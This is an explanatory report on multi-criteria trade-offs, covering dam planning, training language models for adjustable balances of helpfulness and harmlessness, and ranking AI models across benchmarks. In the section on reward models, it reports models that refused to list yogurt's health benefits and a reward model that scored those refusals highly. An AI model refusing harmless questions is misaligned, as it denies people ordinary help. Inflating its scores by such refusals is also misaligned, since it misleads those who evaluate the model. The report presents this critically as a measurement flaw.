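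Ecuador's proposed dams show how much the choice of criteria can matter. Most are high in the Andes, where they would block short stretches of river and emit little greenhouse gas, so basin-wide planning can strongly favour dams that national planning does not. Flecker and colleagues warn that earthquake risk and long transmission lines could make these dams much less attractive. Wu and colleagues had included earthquake risk in their earlier calculations for the Amazon, but the six criteria in the 2022 study did not include it. A government that wanted to build in the Andes would have a reason to leave earthquake risk out.

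Parties can also disagree about how to measure a criterion they all accept. Suppose a state has a legal right to 100 units of water but uses only 60. A 20 per cent cut measured from the legal right would still let it use 80 units, a third more than it uses now, while the same cut measured from current use would leave it with 48. The Upper Basin has long used much less of the Colorado River than a 1922 agreement allows it, so the choice of starting point largely determines who has to give up water.

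Parties can also disagree about the model behind the scores. Osika and colleagues use the Nile as an example. Ethiopia has built a large dam upstream of Sudan and Egypt, and the countries need a joint policy for four reservoirs without knowing how river flows or the demand for water will change. Suppose one policy scores (8, 8) on water supply and electricity in a wet future and (3, 3) in a dry one, while another scores (7, 7) and (5, 5). The first policy is better on both criteria in the wet future, and the second is better on both in the dry one. Countries that disagree about the forecast will therefore disagree about which policy to discard, even if they have the same preferences.

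Parties can reduce this problem by agreeing on the criteria, measurements and forecasts before anyone sees which plans survive, when it is harder to tell whom each choice will favour. They will probably work this out before long, because they know their own circumstances, such as the location of Ecuador's mountains or the amount of water Arizona uses. But after the agreement, a party that wants to save a dominated plan has to name the criterion that the others left out. The others can then ask whether it matters and offer something in return.

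## Training one language model for every balance of helpfulness and harmlessness

The states on the Colorado River have to share one set of rules, but a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can respond differently to each user. It could give cautious answers to a school and franker ones to a toxicologist. Developers want such a model to be *helpful*, which means answering fully, and *harmless*, which means avoiding dangerous or unethical content. These aims can conflict, and the developers do not know what balance each future user will want.

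Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, distinguish three situations that call for different methods. In the first, the weights are known before the program starts learning, so it can usually add up the weighted scores and learn as if there were a single criterion. This fails if the preference is not a weighted sum. Suppose an owner cares only about the lower of two totals, and a program earns (0, 3) on Monday and (3, 0) on Tuesday. The lower total is 3, but the lower score on each day is 0, so adding up the daily lower scores gives 0 instead of 3.

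In the second situation, the weights become known only after learning ends. Roijers and colleagues imagine a transport system that must limit both travel time and pollution, and that pays for pollution at a price that changes daily. Redesigning the system every morning is impossible, so planners can work out in advance a set of plans that includes a best plan for any price, then look up the right one each day.

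In the third situation, nobody ever states weights. A planner may be unable to say how much a beautiful view counts against a faster train line, so the program shows a set of plans and the planner picks one. The Amazon dam study worked this way. A developer who studies a plotted front and picks one setting for all users is also in the third situation, while a chatbot that lets users set the balance belongs to the second.

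### Which options to keep

In the second and third situations, the program has to produce a *coverage set*, which contains a best option for every preference that a user might have. Its size depends on which preferences are possible. If every tenant uses a weighted sum, an agent can keep flats A (9, 1) and C (1, 9) and drop B (4, 4). If tenants may have any preference that favours higher scores, the agent must keep B too, because a tenant who insists on at least 2 on both criteria will want it. In general, a coverage set for weighted sums needs only supported options, while one for any preference that favours higher scores can require the whole Pareto front.

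Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who can send equipment to a place rich in one mineral, one rich in another, or one with a little of both. There may be no market prices at which the third place is best, but the owner might choose it to keep two clients happy.

The smaller set is also enough for arbitrary preferences if people accept random mixtures and care only about averages, because a coin toss between A and C is then better than B.

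### How reward models score replies

To train a language model on helpfulness, developers first need to score its replies. They show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is more helpful. They then train a second program, the *reward model*, to give the preferred reply a higher number. As He, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Model for All*, the training maximises the average of

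log σ(r(preferred reply) − r(rejected reply)),

where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). One can read σ(z) as the probability that a person prefers a reply whose score is z points higher. It is 50 per cent for a gap of 0, 73 per cent for a gap of 1 and 88 per cent for a gap of 2. A separate reward model, trained on judgements of harm, scores harmlessness.

These scores have no natural zero, because adding ten to all of them leaves every gap unchanged. The size of a unit depends on how consistently people judge. If raters agree more about harm than about helpfulness, the harmlessness scores will be further apart, and weighting both at 0.5 will favour harmlessness. The same problem with units arose with the four flats, but here there are no rents or decibels to check the scale against.

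The language model then generates replies, the reward models score them, and training adjusts the language model to raise its average score. A penalty keeps it from differing too much from the original model, which already produces fluent text.

### Four ways to serve weights that arrive later

Let w₁ be the weight on harmlessness and w₂ the weight on helpfulness, with w₁ + w₂ = 1, and let J₁ and J₂ be a model's average scores on the two criteria. The most direct method is to train a separate model to maximise w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ for each weighting. Eleven weightings need eleven training runs, and a user whose weights fall between two of them has to use a model trained for nearby weights.

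A cheaper method trains one model for each criterion and merges them. A language model is a long list of numbers, its parameters. If θ₁ is the list for the most harmless model and θ₂ the list for the most helpful one, the merged model is

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂.

This method, *Rewarded Soups*, requires both models to have the same design and starting point. Averaging their parameters may not give the model that training on the averaged scores would have produced. A variant, *Bone Soups*, trains each model on an uneven mixture of the criteria, such as 70 to 30, and adjusts the merging shares to compensate.

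A third method keeps the two models separate and mixes their probabilities for each next word:

p(word) is proportional to p₁(word)^w₁ × p₂(word)^w₂.

Suppose the helpful model begins its reply with "Sure" 80 per cent of the time and "Sorry" 20 per cent, while the harmless model begins with "Sure" 10 per cent of the time and "Sorry" 90 per cent. With equal weights, the mixture begins with "Sure" 40 per cent of the time. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, it does so 66 per cent of the time.

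This formula has a better justification than merging parameters. If β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model, the ideal model for criterion 1 gives each whole reply a probability proportional to p₀e^(r₁/β), where p₀ is the reply's probability under the original model. Because w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, raising the two ideal models' probabilities to those powers and multiplying them gives a result proportional to p₀e^((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β), which is the ideal model for the weighted sum. This is exact only for whole replies. A program that mixes word by word has to rescale the probabilities at each word, so it only approximates the ideal model, and it has to run both models for every word.

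The fourth method trains a single model that reads the weights in its prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, the program draws weightings from some distribution and maximises the average of

w₁J₁(w) + w₂J₂(w),

where J₁(w) and J₂(w) are the model's average scores when the prompt states the weights w. A user can then type any weighting.

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) measured training time in hours on one graphics processor (GPU) for two criteria and eleven weightings.

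| Method | Training runs | Models to keep | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per weighting | One per weighting | One per weighting | 101.94 |
| Merging parameters (Rewarded Soups) | One per criterion | One per criterion | 18.53 |
| Mixing next-word probabilities | One per criterion | One per criterion, all running at once | Not measured |
| One model that reads the weights (MAESTRO) | 1 | 1 | 8.95 |

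Each run in the first two rows took about 9.3 hours, so nearly all of the saving comes from needing fewer runs. Mixing probabilities should take about as much training as merging, since it can use the same two models.

### Choosing which weightings to train on

The fourth method needs a distribution of training weightings, and using a fixed one can leave some users poorly served. Suppose 90 per cent of the training weightings are easy to serve and 10 per cent are hard. One model scores 6 on the easy ones and 2 on the hard ones, and another scores 5 and 3. The first has the higher average, 5.6 against 4.8, so training selects it, although it serves the hard weightings worse. This conflict arises only because no single model can achieve the best possible score at every weighting. If one could, it would have the highest average under any distribution.

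Nobody knows in advance which weightings will be hard to learn. When Lee and colleagues drew most training weights from near the middle of the range, the model learned a good range of balances between harmlessness and helpfulness. With the same distribution for humour and helpfulness, the model behaved almost identically at every weighting. Drawing more weights from the two ends restored the range of behaviour.

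Their method, *MAESTRO*, therefore changes the distribution during training. An *adversary*, a small routine that tries to make the model's average score as low as possible, controls the distribution through one positive number αᵢ for each criterion. With two criteria, values of (1, 1) spread the weights evenly, (5, 5) concentrates them in the middle and (0.5, 0.5) favours the ends. Each round of training has four steps:

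1. The program draws eight prompts and eight weightings, and the language model replies.
2. For each criterion i, the adversary computes gᵢ, the average of (score − mean score) × (log wᵢ − its expected value). This is negative if the model tended to do worse when criterion i had a high weight.
3. The adversary multiplies αᵢ by e^(−0.1gᵢ), so a criterion with a negative gᵢ gets high weights more often.
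4. The program draws 64 prompts with weightings from the new distribution and trains the language model on them.

In step 2, each reply's score depends on its rank against the other seven on each criterion, so a reward model that produces large numbers does not dominate. The adversary cannot pick only the worst weighting, because training would then improve the model only at that weighting, and the target would jump whenever another weighting became the worst.

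The adversary looks for low scores, but a low score does not always mean that the model serves a user badly. The best flat for a tenant who cares only about rent scores 9, while the best for a tenant with equal weights scores 5. Both tenants have the best flat available to them, yet the adversary would select the second tenant's weights. Looking for the largest shortfall from the best possible score would be better, but finding that score at every weighting takes the separate training runs that MAESTRO is meant to avoid.

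### Measuring a whole front

To compare methods, researchers need to score the whole range of trade-offs each one offers. They usually do this with *hypervolume*. With two criteria, they pick a reference point worse than every option, draw a rectangle from it to each option, and measure the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

With the reference point at (0, 0), the rectangles for A, B and C reach a height of 9 between 0 and 1 on the cheapness axis, 4 between 1 and 4, and 1 between 4 and 9. Their combined area is 9 + 12 + 5 = 26. Without B, it would be 9 + 8 = 17, so B adds 9. A and C each add only 5, although they are the two flats that tenants who use weighted sums would choose.

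Hypervolume doesn't require users to supply weights, but it weights the criteria implicitly. Making flat A one point quieter increases the area by 5, while making it one point cheaper increases the area by 1, so a point of quiet counts five times as much as a point of cheapness. For flat B the two count equally, and for flat C a point of cheapness counts five times as much as a point of quiet.

The ranking also depends on the reference point. With the reference point at (0, 0), A and C together score 17 and B alone scores 16, but at (1, 1) the pair scores 0 and B scores 9. Lee and colleagues put their reference point slightly below the worst score any tested method received on each criterion, so adding one very bad method can change how the others rank. Multiplying all the scores on one criterion by ten doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies every area by ten.

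### How well MAESTRO did

Lee and colleagues used each method to train LLaMA-2-7B, a fairly small open model from 2023. They used two collections of questions to an assistant, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and a set of Reddit posts to summarise. For the posts, the criteria were the quality of the summary and its faithfulness to the original. They tested eleven weightings for each pair of criteria.

Besides the soups, the comparison included two other single-model methods. *Rewards-in-Context* puts target scores in the prompt and trains the model on examples with known scores. *Panacea* draws the weights from a fixed distribution and feeds them into the network's layers. The table shows each method's hypervolume, then its weighted score at the weighting where it scored lowest, both averaged over five runs.

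| Method | Harmless–helpful (BeaverTails) | Humorous–helpful (BeaverTails) | Summary–faithful (Reddit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59; 0.76 | 8.87; 1.08 | 1.48; −0.28 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48; 0.41 | 6.98; 0.67 | 1.47; −0.18 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79; 0.29 | 5.54; 0.35 | 0.92; −0.27 |
| Panacea | 7.72; 0.32 | 4.46; 0.20 | 0.79; −0.62 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60; 0.02 | 4.55; −0.05 | 1.32; −0.24 |

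MAESTRO was clearly ahead on both assistant tasks. It also had the highest weighted score on those tasks, averaged over the eleven weightings, which matters more to users whose preferences are a weighted sum. On the summaries, its lead in hypervolume was much smaller than the variation between runs, and its lowest score was worse than three rivals' lowest scores. Lee and colleagues explain that the two summary criteria hardly conflict, so there was little front to cover.

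The result may understate how well Bone Soups performs, because Lee and colleagues left out one of its steps. They did so because the released code tunes that step on data that overlap with the training set. They also compared MAESTRO with separate models trained for each weighting and found that MAESTRO matched or beat them, though they reported this comparison only in plots. In principle, a model trained for one weighting should do at least as well at that weighting as a shared model, so the separate models had probably not reached their best performance after one pass through the data.

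To isolate the effect of the adversary, Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with three versions that each used a fixed distribution of weightings instead. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the best of these covered the same range of trade-offs as MAESTRO but scored somewhat lower across it. For humour and helpfulness, all three left gaps that MAESTRO filled. So on harmlessness and helpfulness, the pair that matters most for safety, much of MAESTRO's advantage over the soups seems to come from training one model directly on many weightings, with or without an adversary.

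In one example, the weights changed how the model answered when asked which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks, elk and others. With equal weights, it gave a shorter list and advised checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

### Applying weights without training

*MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no training. For each word, it runs an ordinary language model once per criterion with an instruction such as "use concise language", once with no instruction, and once with all the instructions together. It then multiplies the resulting probabilities in the same way as the third method above. With two criteria, each word takes four runs of the model, so the method avoids training but uses more computation for every reply.

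The method also changes the user's weights as it writes. It keeps a running estimate Rₖ of how well the reply satisfies criterion k so far, and makes the new weight proportional to

wₖe^(−Rₖ/τ),

where a large τ keeps the weights close to the user's. If τ is 1 and a user asks for 0.8 and 0.2, the weights become equal once the first criterion is about 1.4 points ahead. This protects a neglected criterion, but it also overrides the exchange rate that the user asked for.

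Luo and colleagues tested this on 945 questions, each with four equally weighted preferences. Another language model scored each reply from 1 to 5 on each preference. The table shows the share of replies that scored at least 3 on all four.

| Model | No instructions | Preferences in the prompt | MATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14% | 19% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21% | 31% | 39% |
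| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 66% | 73% |

For the two larger models, stating the preferences in the prompt brought most of the improvement. Lee and colleagues found that prompting alone barely changed their starting model's replies, but that model was older and had not been trained to follow stated weights. Today's much stronger models may need less special training to respond to a request for more caution. Treating 80 per cent differently from 60 is harder, and these preferences do not test it because they were weighted equally.

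### What a dial for weights can miss

All the trained methods above except Rewards-in-Context rely on weighted sums, so they can miss unsupported trade-offs. Randomising removes this problem in theory. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) uses the fact that a program's attainable average scores form a convex set if the program may randomise, at least in problems with finitely many situations and actions. Every point on the front then maximises some weighted sum of the scores.

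A chatbot's average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness can hide large differences between its replies. A model that refuses half of all questions about hunting and answers the other half in full has middling averages on both criteria, but no user gets a compromise, such as an answer that mentions licences. The averages don't measure what matters to someone who wants that compromise in each reply.

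Even when weights can reach the whole front, most of them may lead to its extremes. He and colleagues used a simple game in which a fisherman can fish or gather wood. They trained nine programs on weighted sums of the two rewards, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9, but one reward or the other dominated the results. Their method trains a single model on many weightings and adds a penalty when the average scores differ too much from the weights. The weights then serve as targets for the scores as well as exchange rates, and the results followed them closely.

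Kubo and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a smoothed version of *Tchebycheff scoring*, which picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. If the ideal is (9, 9) and the weights are equal, the largest shortfall is 8 for A and C but 5 for B, so B wins. They tested their method on simulated control tasks, and it is not clear that it would work as well for language models. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several other nonlinear rules that should have worked in theory but failed in training.

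*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that equal steps in the weights usually produce unequal steps along the front, so a user adjusting the weights may also find that the results change unevenly. If the front is a quarter circle, for example, the best point moves twice as fast when the weights are equal as it does at either end. The paper's method measures the distances between neighbouring results and spaces the weights to make those distances more even. The distances are measured in the reward models' units, so the steps may still seem uneven to users.

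The reward models can also give inaccurate scores. In the HH-RLHF tests, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused to list the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training scored these refusals high, but a different one that Lee and colleagues had not used in training scored them low. A method can therefore look excellent on a front measured with its training reward models because it has learned to refuse harmless questions.

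Mismeasurement can even make criteria appear to conflict. In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two models on one criterion each. The harmlessness reward model scored them 1.12 and −1.23, a large gap, while a language model acting as judge scored them 8.71 and 8.47 for harmlessness, almost no gap. The judge also rated a third model, trained with Tan and colleagues' own method, as more harmless than either and nearly as helpful as the more helpful of the two. By the judge's scores, there was little trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

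Judges have biases, some of them deliberate. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) instructs the judge in its BeaverTails evaluation to put harmlessness before helpfulness, so the overall score already reflects a choice of weights.

### A minimum level in place of a weight

Letting users set the weight on harmlessness raises a different objection. A user who gives it no weight may be asking for help to hurt somebody else, whereas the tenant who gives quiet no weight has to live with the noise. According to this objection, harmlessness should be a minimum requirement that no amount of helpfulness can offset.

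*Safe RLHF*, a method that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, works this way. It trains one model to score helpfulness and a *cost model* to score harm. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) sets out, it then maximises

average helpfulness − β × (distance from the original model), subject to average cost ≤ τ.

The developer has to supply the limit τ instead of weights. Roijers and colleagues point out that this is a strong priority, since any program that meets the limit ranks above any program that breaks it. A model just inside the limit can therefore rank above a far more helpful one just outside it. Once a model meets the limit, reducing harm further does not improve its rank.

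The limit also requires a different kind of data. Comparisons between two replies can show which one is more harmful, but not whether either is acceptable, because adding the same constant to every harm score leaves the comparisons unchanged. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore asks people whether a single reply is safe, and uses their answers to estimate how far the model is from the limit. Its estimates are cautious, so its guarantee covers the model's behaviour throughout data collection as well as after training.

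A common way to enforce a limit on harm is to apply a penalty λ to each unit of harm, raising λ while the model exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. This penalty is still an exchange rate between helpfulness and harm, but training sets it, so nobody has to state it in advance.

This can go wrong with the flats. Suppose an agent wants the cheapest flat with at least 2 points of quiet, which is B, and searches by maximising cheapness + λ × quiet. A wins when λ is below 1 and C wins when it is above 1, so B never wins, and λ swings back and forth around 1. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) says that penalty methods often oscillate in practice or fail to keep to the limit. If the agent chooses A seven times out of eight and C once, the average is (8, 2), which meets the limit, but seven out of eight tenants live in a flat that is too noisy.

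Limits on average harm have the same weakness. A hundred replies with a harm score of 0.5 each have the same average as ninety-nine that score 0 and one that scores 50, and the one very harmful reply may be the one that matters. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) proposes constraining the whole distribution of harm scores, much as the Lorenz tests compare whole distributions of income. Its models were more robust to safety violations than those from Safe RLHF and about as helpful.

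Agnihotri applies the idea of a limit to any set of criteria by maximising one and keeping the others above minimum levels. Varying these levels traces out a front and, unlike varying weights, can in principle find unsupported options such as B. But a developer still has to choose a level, which has no obvious meaning outside the cost model. A limit that holds on average for the training prompts may also fail on real users' questions.

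Developers could also use minimum levels and weights together. They would set the limit on harm, train the model to respect it at every weighting, and let users choose the balance among the remaining criteria. Users could then ask for funnier or more detailed answers, but not more dangerous ones.

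## Ranking AI models on many benchmarks at once

Few people can train a language model to fit the weights they give different criteria, so most choose among finished models. They often use a *leaderboard*, a public table that ranks models by their scores on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Leaderboards usually average the scores, which gives each benchmark equal weight.

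*SlopBench* (2026) scores models on how much "slop", or repetitive AI writing, they produce in four settings. The overall score is the mean of the four, and lower is better. The table shows the nine models with the most slop.

| Model | Email | Essay | Chat | Social | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 39.9 | 42.6 | 32.1 | 47.8 | 40.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 43.4 | 32.1 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 35.6 |
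| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35.1 | 35.1 | 25.1 | 36.0 | 32.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.4 | 31.7 | 24.7 | 32.4 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 | 31.6 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.6 | 31.0 | 28.4 | 33.6 | 31.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | 39.3 | 30.9 | 21.3 | 33.4 | 31.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.7 | 28.9 | 22.8 | 35.6 | 30.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 32.4 | 22.6 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 28.7 |

GPT-5.6 Terra has a better average than Claude Fable 5 but a worse score on essays. Fable 5 ranks above Terra if essays get more than 61 per cent of the weight and the other three settings share the rest equally. A student who wants help with essays should therefore rank the two models differently from a manager who wants help with emails.

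Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. Claude Sonnet 5 has less slop than Mistral Large, Fable 5 and Terra in all four settings, so it dominates them. No model on the list dominates any of the other six. But Sonnet 5 beats Terra by only 0.4 points on email and on social posts, and *SlopBench* counts the two as tied overall because their ranges of plausible ranks overlap. The table also covers only slop, and a user might accept more slop in Fable 5's emails if it solves harder problems.

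### Accuracy against running time

Budgets differ as well as tasks. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) uses data from HELM, a project that records several metrics (called criteria in this report) for each language model. The models answered questions from MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. On one subject, human aging, three OpenAI models from 2023 had these results.

| Model | Accuracy | Time |
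|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November version) | 85.7% | 0.472 s |
| GPT-4 (June version) | 83.4% | 0.406 s |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.2% | 0.380 s |

Each model is either more accurate or faster than each of the others, so all three are undominated. They are also all supported. Moving from GPT-3.5 to the June GPT-4 adds 2.8 percentage points of accuracy per extra hundredth of a second, and moving from the June version to the November version adds 0.34 points per extra hundredth. The June version is therefore best for users who require a gain between these two figures to accept the extra wait. The November version is best for those who would accept a smaller gain, and GPT-3.5 is best for those who require a larger one. The same calculation works for newer models, and with prices instead of times.

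Averaging accuracy and time would require deciding how many seconds a percentage point is worth. To avoid that decision, researchers often use only each model's rank on each metric and combine the ranks.

### When a majority of metrics goes in a circle

The simplest way to combine orders is by majority vote, which ranks one model above another if it does better on most metrics. Gordienko and colleagues show how this can fail on another MMLU subject, formal logic, with output length as a third metric. Shorter times and outputs are better.

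| Model | Accuracy | Time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November version) | 65% | 0.49 s | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 s | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 s | 1.00 byte |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model wins one comparison and loses the other, so majority rule across the three criteria produces no ranking. If a user compares two of the models and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins.

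Majority voting also ignores the size of each difference. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 here because it is slightly faster and slightly briefer, even though it is 25 percentage points less accurate. The choice of measures also sets implicit weights. If an analyst lists two nearly identical measures of accuracy and one of speed, accuracy gets two of the three votes and decides almost every comparison.

Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched every combination of three metrics from a list of six, and counted a subject if any combination produced a cycle among any three models. This shows that cycles are easy to find, but not that most comparisons contain one. In a wider test of 198,702 combinations of subjects, models and metrics, 94 per cent had a consistent majority ranking, compared with 67 per cent for random orders. Many of those combinations included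 several measures of accuracy, which rarely disagree. With only one measure of accuracy, plus time and length, the share with a consistent ranking fell to 81 per cent.

Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, because every model gets a single number. But adding a model to the list can change the order of the models already on it. For each subject, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least two of the original 15 changed places.

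In world history, for example, Claude 3 Opus ranked third overall and GPT-3.5 fifth until Llama 2 was added. Llama 2 was less accurate than all the others, so it changed none of their ranks on accuracy. It was faster than Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it moved Opus down a place on time but not GPT-3.5. Opus fell to fifth overall, behind GPT-3.5, although neither model had changed. The worst-case ratio for animal welfare reforms had the same weakness.

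### Arrow's theorem and ways round it

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every method of this kind has some such fault. Suppose there are at least three options and at least two criteria, and that each criterion ranks all the options. Arrow showed that no method can turn every possible combination of these rankings into a consistent overall ranking while meeting three conditions:

- If every criterion ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
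- The overall order of two options depends only on how the criteria order those two.
- No single criterion always decides the result.

Majority voting meets all three conditions but can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Average rank always produces one but breaks the second condition.

A weighted sum of the original scores has neither problem, since each model's total depends only on its own scores. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem covers only methods that use rankings and ignore the size of the gaps between scores. But a weighted sum requires someone to decide how many points on one benchmark are worth a point on another.

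Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to relax his requirement that a method work for every possible combination of rankings. Real metrics follow patterns; for instance, larger models tend to be more accurate but slower. Gordienko and colleagues examine three patterns under which majority voting gives a consistent ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions.

The best-known restriction on rankings is *single-peakedness*. It holds when the models can be lined up so that, under each metric, one model ranks highest and the others rank lower as you move away from it in either direction. On the human aging benchmark, the order is the November GPT-4, the June GPT-4, then GPT-3.5. The November GPT-4 ranks first on accuracy, the June GPT-4 on length and GPT-3.5 on time.

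If the number of metrics is odd and they are ordered by where their top-ranked models fall on the line, the top model on the middle metric, here the June GPT-4, beats each other model on a majority of metrics. It ranks above any model to its left on the middle metric and on every metric whose top model is further right, which together are a majority. The same argument applies to models on its right. The formal logic example has no such line, because the middle of three models on a line can never come last on a metric, and in that example each model comes last on at least one.

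The second pattern, *group separability*, requires that any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that every metric ranks all of one group above all of the other, though the metrics may disagree about which group is better. This pattern also needs an odd number of metrics. In the third pattern, no two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models.

Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. At least one pattern held in all 57 subjects for 46.5 per cent of these combinations. Single-peakedness held in all 57 subjects for 99 per cent of the combinations with only accuracy metrics, but for 33 per cent of those that included time or length. So the patterns are most reliable when the metrics hardly conflict and users need the least help.

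These patterns were rarer still in data from OpenML, a platform for sharing machine-learning results. The data cover seven classifiers on 80 data sets, scored on accuracy, training time and the time needed to classify new cases. Only four data sets showed one of the patterns. Majority voting still gave a complete, consistent ranking on 40 of the 80, because the patterns guarantee such a ranking but are not required for it. On another 21, one classifier beat all the others even though the full ranking contained a cycle or a tie.

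When no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues suggest a shortlist, which is the smallest group whose members each beat every model outside it. The user then chooses from the shortlist by whatever matters most, such as accuracy. The shortlist was shorter than the full list of models on 18 of the remaining 19 data sets. It would not help in the formal logic example, because it contains all three models.

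A consistent ranking can still depend on which questions the exam happened to include. When Gordienko and colleagues redrew the MMLU questions at random and recalculated all three metrics, the original winner still beat every other model 87 per cent of the time, and the whole ranking stayed the same 76 per cent of the time.

### Dominance across many data sets

Rankings discard the size of differences, and weighted sums require a decision about how much a gain on one benchmark is worth on another. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method between the two. It uses the size of a difference where the scale makes it meaningful, and leaves options unranked when the evidence does not show which is better.

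The analyst first sorts the metrics into two kinds. On a *cardinal* metric, equal differences count equally, so a rise in accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent is worth as much as a rise from 80 to 90. On an *ordinal* metric, only the order matters. Human ratings from 1 to 5 are usually ordinal. Running times are also ordinal if they vary with the computer and the analyst trusts only the labels "slow", "medium" and "fast".

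A valuation assigns a value to each list of scores and must respect these scales. A list that is at least as good as another on every metric must have at least as high a value. An improvement must also count for at least as much as another if it is at least as large on every cardinal metric and covers the other's whole step on every ordinal metric. For example, moving from slow to fast covers moving from medium to fast. One classifier dominates another, in the sense of *generalised stochastic dominance*, if its average value over the data sets is at least as high under every such valuation and higher under at least one. Atkinson's theorem involves a similar comparison of incomes, based on whether every welfare function in a large family agrees.

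*Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that compares classifiers on accuracy and training speed across four data sets. The results for two of the classifiers are below.

| Classifier | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Data set 3 | Data set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.75, slow | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.96, slow |
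| Third | 0.99, slow | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast | 0.75, slow |

The third classifier does better than the second on the first two data sets and worse on the other two, so neither dominates. But if all four data sets are equally likely to resemble the user's next problem, it doesn't matter which data set each result came from. Both classifiers achieve (0.75, slow), (0.85, fast) and (0.91, fast). The third classifier's remaining result is (0.99, slow) and the second's is (0.96, slow), so the third dominates. This is the same step as treating people as interchangeable when comparing incomes.

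More pairs of classifiers can be ranked when a metric is cardinal, meaning that the sizes of its differences can be compared. Suppose two classifiers are both fast on two data sets. The first has accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, and the second has 0.7 on both. The first is therefore better by 0.2 on one data set and worse by 0.1 on the other. Every permitted valuation counts the larger difference for more, so the first classifier dominates.

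That conclusion depends on an assumption about preferences. A hospital that wants reliable results from every scanner might prefer an accuracy of 0.7 on both, just as someone who dislikes inequality might prefer an even distribution of income. Treating accuracy as cardinal rules out this preference. The hospital could treat accuracy as ordinal instead, but it could then rank fewer pairs of models.

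#### Testing for luck

The data sets in a benchmark are only a sample of the problems a classifier might be used on, so Jansen and colleagues also provide a statistical test. To check whether a classifier belongs on the front, they calculate each rival's smallest advantage over it in average value under any permitted valuation. A strongly negative figure suggests that the rival does not dominate it. To see whether chance could explain the figure, they reshuffle the two classifiers' results many times and count how often the result is at least as low. They place the classifier on the front, at the chosen level of confidence, only if it passes this test against every rival.

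They applied the method to the OpenML data, treating accuracy as cardinal and the two times as ordinal. Under ordinary dominance on every data set, all seven classifiers were on the Pareto front. Under generalised stochastic dominance, only three remained in this sample: random forests, a decision-tree method called CART, and nearest neighbours, which classifies a case from the most similar known cases. CART dominated all four of the eliminated classifiers.

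The statistical test supported a more cautious conclusion. Jansen and colleagues tested whether rivals dominated support vector machines, one of the methods that CART dominated in the sample. At a strict significance level, they could show that four rivals did not dominate support vector machines, but they could not rule out dominance by CART or logistic regression. The result for the four rivals would have held even if up to 7 of the 80 data sets had come from a very different source. When they treated accuracy as ordinal too, no comparison was statistically significant, so the significant results depended on treating accuracy as cardinal.

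*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) applied the same test to writing. It compared human continuations of 50 openings from Wikipedia and Wikinews with those of a small language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, under five methods of choosing the next word. The cardinal metric was an automatic quality score, and the ordinal metrics were ratings by two of the researchers, who did not know which text was which.

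The human text was on the front at the 5 per cent significance level, meaning that none of the five methods dominated it. This is much weaker than showing that people write better. The result is also fragile, since it would hold if one prompt came from a different source, but not if more did. Such tests are uncommon in the field. Garces Arias and colleagues found that the share of text-generation papers using statistical inference fell from 33 per cent in 2022 to 28 per cent in 2024.

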